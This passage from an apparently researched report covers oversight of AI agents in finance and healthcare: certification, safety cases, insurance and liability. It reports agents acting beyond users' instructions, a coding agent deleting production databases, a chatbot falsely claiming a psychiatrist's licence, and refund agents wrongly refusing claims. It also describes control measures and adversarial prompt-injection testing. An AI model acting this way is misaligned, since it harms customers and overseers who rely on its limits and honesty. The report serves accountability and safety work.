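*score = estimate − λ × uncertainty*

where *λ* is the component's degree of caution. The check on each component was that two applicants with the same score, in the same circumstances, must get the same decision. Every component passed every time. However, the thin-file applicants lost more points for uncertainty, so fewer of them reached the threshold for approval.

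A shared signal about losses made the components more cautious over 400 steps. Across 20 runs, the average gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, about eight times the 5-point limit the researchers had chosen. They then added a monitor that measured the gap across all the components. Whenever the gap passed 5 points, the system reduced some components' authority and applied a correction. The gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

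The researchers present this as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in real banks. The components were simple formulas, not AI agents built on language models, and the researchers set the components' caution to rise slightly on average at each step. The monitor received immediate, accurate measurements of the gap, which a bank would lack if it did not know which group each applicant belonged to. The simulation also left out what the corrections would cost the business.

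The failure was also caused as much by a narrow check as by the number of components. A single cautious component would treat applicants with little credit history the same way, and anyone who compared approval rates by group would notice. The simulation therefore gives good reason to measure results at the end of a process, but it is weak evidence of how often interacting agents cause harm. A bank that handles refunds can easily apply the lesson by timing each claim from the customer's first message to the payment and comparing final outcomes across groups.

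Some joint failures involve several firms, as when trading agents at different banks learn to manipulate a market together. No single firm has the data to see the pattern. Kurshan and colleagues propose that authorities run their own monitoring agents on anonymised data from many firms. To act in time, an authority would need that data almost continuously, much more often than banks' periodic reports provide it.

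### Agents that customers bring

A bank can test and limit its own agent, but it has little control over an outside agent that logs in with a customer's password. Madison Mills of Axios reported in October (*Scoop*, 2026) that major American banks were finding such agents in customers' accounts. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, and banks often could not tell whether a customer had directed the activity. The report relies on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, although sources said it had begun blocking outside agents.

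Other large banks restricted access that month. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can share read-only data through certain providers. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan is keeping outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready. In November it also began blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers had given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026).

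Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, "without further verification", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. This makes the customer responsible for watching the agent but doesn't help the bank detect a faulty one. Some smaller banks are taking the opposite course and giving agents access, according to Yang in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

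The large banks have a commercial reason for caution too. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If customers' agents demanded 3%, the three banks would pay about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The security concern can still be genuine, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether a bank still blocks transfers that a customer has confirmed in person. Requiring confirmation protects the customer, but blocking a confirmed transfer to a better-paying account mainly protects the bank's deposits.

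Read-only access is a workable compromise for now. The data company Plaid provides it for American users of the assistant Instinct, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). This kind of separate connection lets a bank recognise the software and cut it off without locking out the customer, but the software could still leak what it reads. Madison Mills reports that banks are also preparing "day after" plans to secure accounts or restore customers' access quickly if an agent causes serious harm.

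Customers' assistants would also affect the bank's refund agent. They would make filing a claim almost effortless, so the number of claims could double, and a limit on daily refusals would then trigger alarms even if the agent's decisions were as good as before. The bank should therefore set limits on rates as well as counts. An assistant could also reword a refused claim and submit it again. If the refund agent wrongly accepts an invalid claim 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 versions is about 33%. The bank can prevent this by linking every claim to the card transactions it concerns and sending any repeat to a clerk.

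## Getting outside assurance: certificates, audits and insurance

A bank can inspect its own tests, logs and alarms, but its customers and business partners usually can't, so they often rely on assurance, which is evidence from testing, audit or certification that controls exist and work. Before relying on any certificate, a reader should ask who checked what, against which criteria, on which version and for how long, and who paid.

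Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical refund agent advertises it as "certified". That could mean that an auditor read the supplier's policies, or that a tester attacked last year's version in a demonstration account. Neither check would show whether the agent refuses valid claims once the bank has added its own refund policy, payment tool and £100 limit.

### Certifying the organisation

The best-known AI certificate applies to the organisation rather than the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs the AI it provides or uses. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation meets them. They might confirm that the refund bank assesses each agent's risks and investigates incidents, but they do not measure how often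 the refund agent is wrong.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, with surveillance audits in between, according to startiso's online course *Module 5*. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's concept of an organisation as quite flexible. This gives a firm some say over what its certificate covers, so a reader should check that the stated scope includes the department that runs the agent. The standard is voluntary, and no law requires certification, according to *ISO 42001*, a guide from the compliance vendor DataGuard.

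ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets out what the firms that issue these certificates must do to show competence, consistency and reliability. It adds to a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from selling management-system consultancy so that they don't audit their own advice. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow the rules. The British certifier BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain.

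### Certifying the agent

AIUC-1 is a certificate for a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's 51 current requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

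Requirement B006 says that firms must prevent an agent from acting beyond its intended scope and authorised privileges. The standard suggests restricting the agent to approved services and raising an alert when it tries to reach others. Under B006, checking each tool call against a policy before it runs is optional. Requirement D003 partly makes up for this by calling for approved functions, validated inputs, rate limits and transaction caps. Human approval of sensitive actions is also optional, so a certified refund agent could pay every claim without a clerk's approval. Joshi and colleagues observe that B006 defines what a firm must control but lets the firm choose the mechanism. Two certified agents may therefore have controls of very different strength.

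Requirement D004 calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The firm supplies its list of permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of past calls. The testers then try to make the agent take forbidden actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its scope.

An agent that never exceeds its £100 ceiling but refuses one valid claim in 20 could do well on that test. Another requirement, C012, covers risks that the customer defines, so the bank should insist on including wrongful refusals. The requirements specify how often these tests take place but set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer needs to see the results as well as the certificate.

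Schellman, the first audit firm to offer the assessment, describes a certification process of four to eight weeks in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). After the parties agree which agent to assess, AIUC looks for gaps in its controls and helps the client close them. AIUC then runs adversarial tests on the agent, including prompt injections and attempts to extract data. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months if quarterly testing continues, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a certified supplier.

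BSI now audits operational controls for the scheme (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). These prominent partners make the certificate easier to sell, but their involvement is not evidence that it predicts safe behaviour.

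### Approvals with legal force

A medical device maker generally needs the FDA's permission to sell all but the lowest-risk devices in the United States. For many products, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence.

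IDx-DR, an autonomous product that passed a De Novo review, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The study covered one task with one kind of input. An agent that questions patients, searches their records and adjusts their medicines has many more functions to test, which is one difficulty facing the ADVOCATE teams as they prepare their applications.

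The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For credit scoring, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the provider do the assessment itself. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A bank that builds its own credit agent is the provider and makes its own declaration. A CE mark on a credit agent therefore usually means that its maker takes legal responsibility for claiming that it conforms, and does not show that anyone independent has tested it. Many medical devices, by contrast, need an examination by a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state.

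| | What it examines | Main evidence | Renewal | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Every three years, with audits in between | None by itself |
| AIUC-1 | An identified agent and its controls | Control evidence and adversarial tests | Yearly, with tests at least quarterly | None by itself |
| FDA authorisation | A medical device for a stated use | Technical tests, comparison with an existing device or clinical data, depending on risk | No fixed expiry, but significant changes may need a new review | Permits US sale for that use |
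| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | Technical documentation and quality management, which an outside body examines in some cases | After a substantial modification; outside bodies' certificates also expire | Required before EU sale or use |

### When the certified agent changes

Each of these approvals works best if what was examined stays the same, but an agent's model, instructions and tools may all change within a month. With quarterly tests, a harmful change made on a random day will go untested for about 45 days on average. At 2,000 claims a day, the refund agent would decide 90,000 claims in that time.

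One remedy is to agree on changes in advance. The FDA allows this through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The maker of a prescription agent might get permission to update the component that reads photographed labels if the retrained version passes a fixed test. The plan could not cover turning a refill service into one that starts new treatments, because that would change the intended use. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

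The refund bank could write such a plan with its assessor. The plan might let the bank reword customer messages after rerunning its standard test claims. Switching to a new model would require those tests and a period of shadow running. Raising the payment cap or adding a tool would suspend the certificate until the assessor had reviewed the change.

The firm needs retesting triggers for changes that nobody planned. AIUC recommends reassessment after material changes to the model, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, oversight or customers, and after a serious incident or near miss. A numerical trigger can miss a serious decline, depending on which measure it uses. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should need formal approval. If the refund agent's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, the change would be less than 10%, but the agent would make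 five times as many errors. A trigger based on the error rate would detect the decline much sooner.

AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, if the firm can show that the rest is unaffected. This is hard to show for an agent, since a new paragraph about hotel deposits might alter how it handles suspected fraud. Rerunning automated tests takes little effort, so the bank should rerun all of them and use the narrower approach only for interviews and document reviews.

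The bank could shorten the wait between tests by sending its assessor each night's test results, the versions in use and any incidents. The assessor could then publish whether the certificate is valid, restricted or suspended, so a buyer would see its current status instead of last year's result. The assessor would still need to run some tests itself, because a bank that supplies all the evidence can leave out bad results.

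### Making the argument explicit

A certificate usually records that an agent met a list of requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and critics can challenge that argument. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and military aviation uses them too.

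Suppose the refund bank claims that version 3 of its agent can pay out no more than £60,000 before the bank stops it, and wrongly refuses at most 0.2% of valid claims. Its safety case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than £100 per claim or make more than 300 payments an hour | Payment software blocked every excess payment in tests | Could one employee change the limits? |
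| The bank can stop it within two hours | Six rehearsals, the slowest taking 70 minutes | All six took place on weekday mornings |
| It wrongly refuses at most 0.2% of valid claims | Reviewers found no wrongful refusals among 1,500 valid claims in shadow running | Reviewers may have missed some |
| The evidence applies to the agent now in use | Versions of the model, instructions and tools match the test records | The supplier may have changed the model without notice |

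The third claim looks sound at first, since a clean run of 1,500 cases gives an upper bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%. But suppose seeded errors show that reviewers catch only 70% of wrongful refusals. The bound then becomes

*3 / (0.7 × 1,500) ≈ 0.29%*

and the claim fails. The bank would need about 2,140 clean cases to support it. The second claim is also doubtful at night, so the bank needs a lower hourly limit after office hours until it has rehearsed a night-time stop.

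A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A firm whose agent has run for a year without a known disaster could easily make the same assumption. The column of doubts is therefore the most valuable part of the table, and someone who gains nothing from the agent's release should fill it in.

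### What insurers ask and what they cover

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if it misjudges the agent. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, considers this more concrete accountability than a voluntary code. Lovable, a platform for building software with AI, was certified under the AIUC-1 standard in August. Stan reports that customers of a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard targets. Other accounts describe the insurance as a product that certification makes available, so a bank should check in the policy whether it is an insured party.

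To price insurance for the refund agent, an underwriter needs to know how much the bank could lose. AIUC's submission suggests several measures of exposure, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can start, the records it can read, the systems it depends on, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. Several of these are inputs to the formula for the greatest loss before the agent is stopped. A bank that has done that calculation and rehearsed shutting the agent down can give an underwriter much better answers than one that has only a policy document.

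Insurers learn much less from the usual questions about cybersecurity. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell evidence about AI risk to underwriters. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Standard preventive cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Public reports are not a representative sample, and Kenneally judged the incidents herself. Still, the result makes sense for agents, because a login check does not verify that an authorised agent is refunding the right customer.

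Existing insurance may not cover the loss either. In January the insurance data company Verisk released standard generative AI exclusions that American insurers can add to general liability policies. By mid-2026, according to Hinton, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force across 49 states. Kenneally cautions that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it, so the number does not show how many firms have lost cover.

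Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. If a criminal uses prompt injection to steal card records through the refund agent, a cyber policy may well pay. Coverage is less certain when an agent causes a loss using access the firm deliberately gave it, because there may be no attacker and no unauthorised login. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes one such loss, in which a coding agent deleted a software company's production databases in April. Some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

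To fill this gap, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer specialist cover for risks such as poor model performance and false outputs. Kenneally warns that these policies are usually narrow and may have low limits. The customer also bears part of each loss, called the retention. With a maximum loss of £60,000 and a retention of £50,000, the refund bank could recover at most £10,000 for wrong payments. FCA rules would also forbid the bank from insuring itself against an FCA fine.

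Insurance premiums are a poor guide to safety for now, because insurers have little claims history for agents and must also allow for many customers failing at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss in a given year. It expects £1 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, more than five banks will claim in only about one year in 2,000. If all the banks use the same model and fail together, the insurer faces a £100 million bill in one year out of 100. A high premium, or a refusal to insure, may therefore reflect how widely an agent's model is used more than any weakness in the agent. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for simultaneous losses of this kind.

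In Utah, Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. An injured patient may therefore be able to get compensation, and the insurer has a reason to ask about errors. The coverage is weak evidence of safety, though, because insurers also cover careless doctors if the premium is high enough. It also pays only for harm that somebody notices and attributes to the prescription.

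### Whether certified agents cause less harm

No published study compares the harm caused by certified and uncertified agents. The nearest evidence is Bousetouane's finding that readiness scores are linked to test failures, but it doesn't cover live use. Kenneally's analysis shows that older cyber controls miss most reported AI incidents, but it doesn't show that newer controls would have prevented them.

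Certification should help somewhat, because adversarial testing can find flaws that a supplier then fixes, and a yearly deadline gives managers a reason to finish neglected work. The most persuasive evidence a certifier could publish today would be the serious flaws its tests found, how many the suppliers fixed, and how many came back in later tests.

Even if certified agents have fewer incidents, the certificate may not be the cause, because careful suppliers are probably more willing to pay for one. A certificate can also do harm if it makes buyers less careful. Suppose a bank's uncertified agent gets 2% of claims wrong, and clerks who review every claim catch 70% of the errors, so 0.6% of claims reach customers with an error. The bank then switches to a certified agent that gets only 1% wrong and, reassured by the certificate, stops the reviews. The share of claims that reach customers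 with an error rises to 1%.

AIUC sells certification, so the related concessions in its submission carry some weight. The company accepts that certificates should inform a bank's judgement without replacing it, and that a supplier's certificate does not show that the bank has configured the agent properly. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence".

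### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Critics doubt that an auditor will be strict with a client who can take its business elsewhere. Zeltser raises this concern about AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, because the supplier chooses the auditor and largely decides which agent to submit. He is more concerned about AIUC itself, which writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has another conflict of interest because, by Schellman's account, it helps clients fix weaknesses and then tests the result.

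The best evidence that this problem is real and can be fixed comes from a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their accuracy with repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

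Accreditation is the usual answer to the objection. A certifier that passes a bad client risks losing its accreditation and the fees from all its other clients. This risk is a deterrent for ISO/IEC 42001, though accreditation bodies also charge the certifiers they oversee. It is a weaker deterrent for AIUC-1, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. BSI mentions its three accreditations on the page where it offers AIUC-1 audits, but they are for ISO/IEC 42001.

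Liability is a second deterrent. A negligent auditor may have to compensate its client, but the supplier often commissions the audit, so the refund bank is not the client. Since the House of Lords decided *Caparo v Dickman* in 1990, outsiders who rely on an audit have generally found it hard to sue the auditor in England. To strengthen any later claim, the bank can ask the auditor to agree in writing that the bank may rely on the report. A refusal may suggest that the auditor lacks confidence in its own work.

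AIUC's founders' third reply is that the company would bear losses directly when agents it certified caused them. How much incentive this gives AIUC to certify strictly depends on how each loss is split between AIUC and the insurers at Lloyd's. If AIUC earned mainly fees and commissions, it could profit from lenient certification for years before the claims arrived.

An audited firm's power to choose its examiner, and to drop one that finds too many problems, probably compromises an audit more than the fact that the firm pays for it. Device makers also pay the FDA for its reviews, but they cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. Banks that buy the same agent could take much of this power away from the supplier by jointly appointing an assessor, paying it from a common fund and having a second tester repeat a random sample of its tests. On a smaller scale, a single bank can run 50 randomly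 chosen test cases from the supplier's report on its own configured agent.

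## Deciding who answers when an agent causes harm

Suppose the refund agent refuses the customer's valid £84 claim, although the bank's tests, audits and insurance are all in order. She wants her money and a reason. The FCA may want to know which executive was in charge, and the bank may want its supplier to pay. The word "accountability" covers all of these obligations, which can fall on different parties.

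### Responsibility, explanation, liability and discipline

Responsibility for a task belongs to whoever has the job of getting it done. A bank's head of refunds is responsible for correct decisions whether clerks or an agent make them. A firm owes an explanation to anyone entitled to ask for one. A customer can ask the bank why it refused her a refund, and the bank's supervisor can ask for much more. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate the injured person, and here it normally falls on the bank, not the head of refunds. Discipline is a penalty from a supervisor or professional body, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and does not by itself compensate the customer.

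Each kind of responsibility can exist without the others. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment even if no employee was at fault. The FCA could discipline an executive for careless oversight even after the bank had repaid everyone. An engineer at the supplier may have caused the error but owe the customer no explanation. The agent cannot compensate the customer or lose a licence, so each obligation has to rest with a person or an organisation.

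### What a senior manager would have to show

Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, a person needs approval from the FCA or the PRA before taking a senior role at a bank. The bank files a statement of that person's responsibilities and keeps a map of how all its managers' responsibilities fit together. These records should therefore show which manager is responsible for the refund agent before it decides a claim. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi of PA Consulting argue in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that this should be the executive who runs the affected business. A second executive would set the firm's standards for testing and controlling agents, but would not become accountable for the refunds.

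The executive then has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or end a breach by the bank. The regulator can fine, publicly censure or ban her under this duty if it proves that the bank broke a requirement, that she was responsible for the activity at the time, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. A separate rule requires her to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the result. Software is not a person, so she would be delegating to the head of refunds and overseeing how he uses the agent.

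Suppose a fault makes the agent refuse 600 valid claims, and the bank misses the legal deadline for all of them. The regulator can easily prove the breach and the executive's responsibility, so her defence depends on what she did beforehand. Her monthly reports showed that the agent decided 98% of claims within a minute and that complaints had fallen, but neither figure would reveal wrongful refusals. Her position is weak if she never asked for a figure that would reveal them. It is much stronger if she asked in March how many refusals were wrong, found that nobody knew, and had clerks start checking 200 a month, even though the fault still occurred. She would also want records of the limits she approved, the test results she saw and any changes she ordered. Finn and colleagues sensibly propose testing whether the executive understands the agent's purpose, limits and warning signs well enough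 to challenge its use and to act when it goes wrong.

The closest precedent is the PRA's 2023 fine of £81,620 against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its IT supplier properly, or that it had obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts an agent vendor's accuracy figures without having anyone check them takes a similar risk.

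### Accountability on paper

Finn and colleagues worry that executives will be accountable for work they know too little about. Agents make thousands of decisions faster than anyone can follow, internal reports understate the exceptions, and harmful patterns develop before managers can see them. The bank can then name an accountable executive but cannot show what she knew or questioned, so the accountability regime would remain legally intact but have little practical effect.

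The reply is that the duty itself makes firms monitor their agents. An executive who cannot see how an agent performs cannot show that she took reasonable steps, so she has a personal reason to block its launch until the bank can monitor it. Finn and colleagues broadly accept this. They think the regime needs better evidence from firms but doesn't need a new legal test, although PA Consulting has a commercial interest in firms wanting help with that evidence.

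The TSB fine supports the reply because it gave other executives a reason to question their suppliers. But regulators have rarely fined individual managers, and far more firms in the British survey described earlier had AI policies than ongoing monitoring. That gap suggests the duty alone has not made monitoring universal, though it may be less alarming than it looks because many of those firms use agents only to support decisions.

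The duty also has a weakness that more enforcement would not fix. The regulator judges what is "reasonable" by what it could expect of someone in that position. If no bank measures wrongful refusals, an executive can argue that not measuring them was reasonable. The FCA could remove that defence by telling firms which figures it expects an executive to have, such as an estimated error rate for refusals.

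### One refusal, three firms

Suppose the error began when the model's developer released an update that sometimes misclassifies settled charges as temporary holds. The vendor that built the refund agent on that model passed the update on to the bank without testing it on hotel claims. The bank did not rerun its own tests, and the agent refused the customer a refund.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published in March by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators, describes accountability as split between model providers, system providers and the firms that deploy the result. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". For a bank's refund agent, the model provider can build in logging and emergency shutdown, the system provider can adapt those tools to refunds, and the bank can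 oversee the agent in use. The DRCF lists wrongly denied refunds among the possible harms. It also warns that customers may not know which organisation to contact, and that errors can be hard to trace when they pass between agents. At the launch of the forum's work on agents, its chief executive, Kate Jones, said that liability "becomes blurry" when agents make autonomous decisions, according to ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026).

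For this customer, liability is fairly clear. The four regulators agree that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying firm's legal responsibility. The DRCF paper is a discussion document and sets no policy, but one of the DRCF's members, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has issued guidance on the same point. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Using refunds as an example, the CMA tells firms to have an experienced person regularly check that the agent's decisions reflect the customer's request and rights.

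The customer should therefore complain to the bank. If the bank rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so she does not have to prove which software failed. If she accepts the decision, it binds the bank. She could also sue the bank. Suing the vendor or the developer would be much harder, because she has no contract with either and English negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses caused by a stranger.

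The three firms lack a clear answer. *Governing AI Agents* lists how to divide liability along this chain among the field's unresolved problems, and some businesses that responded to the DRCF asked regulators to clarify developers' responsibilities. The customer is also worse off if her own AI assistant filed the claim and left out a fact. The bank may then have decided correctly based on what it received, and she would have to pursue the assistant's provider.

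### What the courts have decided

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which respondents also raised with the DRCF. In 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

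The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information without moving any money. Even so, the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that acts. A customer has no way to know that one part of a company's service is less reliable than another.

In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the vendor Workday for discrimination over software that screens job applicants for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated some rejections of applicants to it. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, vendors whose products make decisions for clients will find it harder to argue that only the client is responsible.

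### What a contract can shift

A contract can determine which firm ends up bearing the cost. Suppose the faulty update causes 3,000 wrongful refusals. The bank owed those refunds anyway, so its extra cost is £80 per customer for handling and compensation, or £240,000 in total. Its contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, £100,000, and the vendor's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at £20,000. The bank therefore bears £140,000, the vendor £80,000 and the developer £20,000, although the developer's update started the problem. A bank that wants the developer to test more carefully has to negotiate higher caps in both contracts, and a small bank may lack the bargaining power to do so.

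*Agentic AI and consumers*, by the law firm Cripps, advises firms to test agents thoroughly before buying them and to obtain contractual protection. If a bank's agent refuses a customer's request, for example, the bank has to explain the refusal, so it needs a right to the vendor's records and help with complaints as well as financial protection.

The bank cannot use a contract to escape its duties to the customer. The Payment Services Regulations do not let the two agree that the bank may ignore the regulations, except where they expressly allow it. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term that excludes liability for careless service does not bind her, so a warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not defeat her claim. The bank also cannot require her to claim from the vendor first. If the FCA fines one of the bank's executives, FCA rules forbid the bank to pay the fine.

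Utah has put similar limits into its agreements. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients keep all their malpractice remedies, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Patients still have to take different complaints to different bodies, with general concerns going to the Office, those about a clinician to the licensing division, and those about deception to the consumer protection division.

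### Utah's licensing dispute

In medicine, deciding who answers for an AI system starts with deciding who may allow it to do licensed work. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's prescription pilot "pending further discussion". The signatories, 11 of the board's 14 members, argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without it, they said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was in use.

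The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians were approving every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the board's role was advisory. The department added that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting. It invited the board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest experts.

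That reply was convincing for the first phase, but it did not address the later one, in which physicians would check only a sample. It also did not fully answer the complaint about consultation, because experts chosen by officials can improve a plan but are less free than a licensing board to oppose it publicly.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension in May. At a public meeting on 18 June, board member Jonathan Olsen suggested a working group. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), another member, James Sutton, said the discussion had started with "how do we do this" when it should have started with "should we do this". The board then set up an AI working group, which now meets the Office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. Slides from the State of Utah list the group's tasks, which include reviewing each system's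 scope and the evidence of its competence. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Fierce Healthcare that he wanted no sense of infighting. The board did not gain a veto, and the pilot was never suspended.

### Who may authorise a machine

The *Utah Code* provides for agreements that let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. Both the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency that regulates the work must sign. A state agreement does not confer federal approval. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That signal gives a company less protection than an authorisation would.

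It is harder to say whether these are the right people. Physicians know best how a refill can go wrong, but a machine that does their work threatens their income. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and the Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Utah's Office is inclined to favour such machines, since one of its three stated objectives is to foster innovation. It would be safer if lawmakers decided which kinds of work a machine may do, the board published its clinical advice before each launch, and the official who signs answered that advice in writing.

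ABC News reported that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". In one respect the agreement is weaker than a licence, because the state may end it at any time and for any reason, while a physician facing the loss of a licence is entitled to a fair procedure. The state also has each prescription issued under the name of a licensed physician, the prescriber of record. Once physicians review only a sample, most renewals would carry the name of someone who may never have seen them. That physician would have the same problem as the senior manager, but could be sued or disciplined over an individual patient. The physician's best defence would be the protocol the system followed, so it matters who wrote the protocol and who can change it.

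Other states have chosen differently. Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Pennsylvania has brought an enforcement action against Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after a chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes this as the first such action by a state. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US think tank, would go further than Utah by licensing AI services as a new type of health care provider. The national federation of medical boards told Utah's board in June that its own guidance covered AI only as an aid to clinicians. It now also wants tighter accountability for autonomous systems, as Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter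 oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*.

### Negligence, strict liability and compulsory insurance

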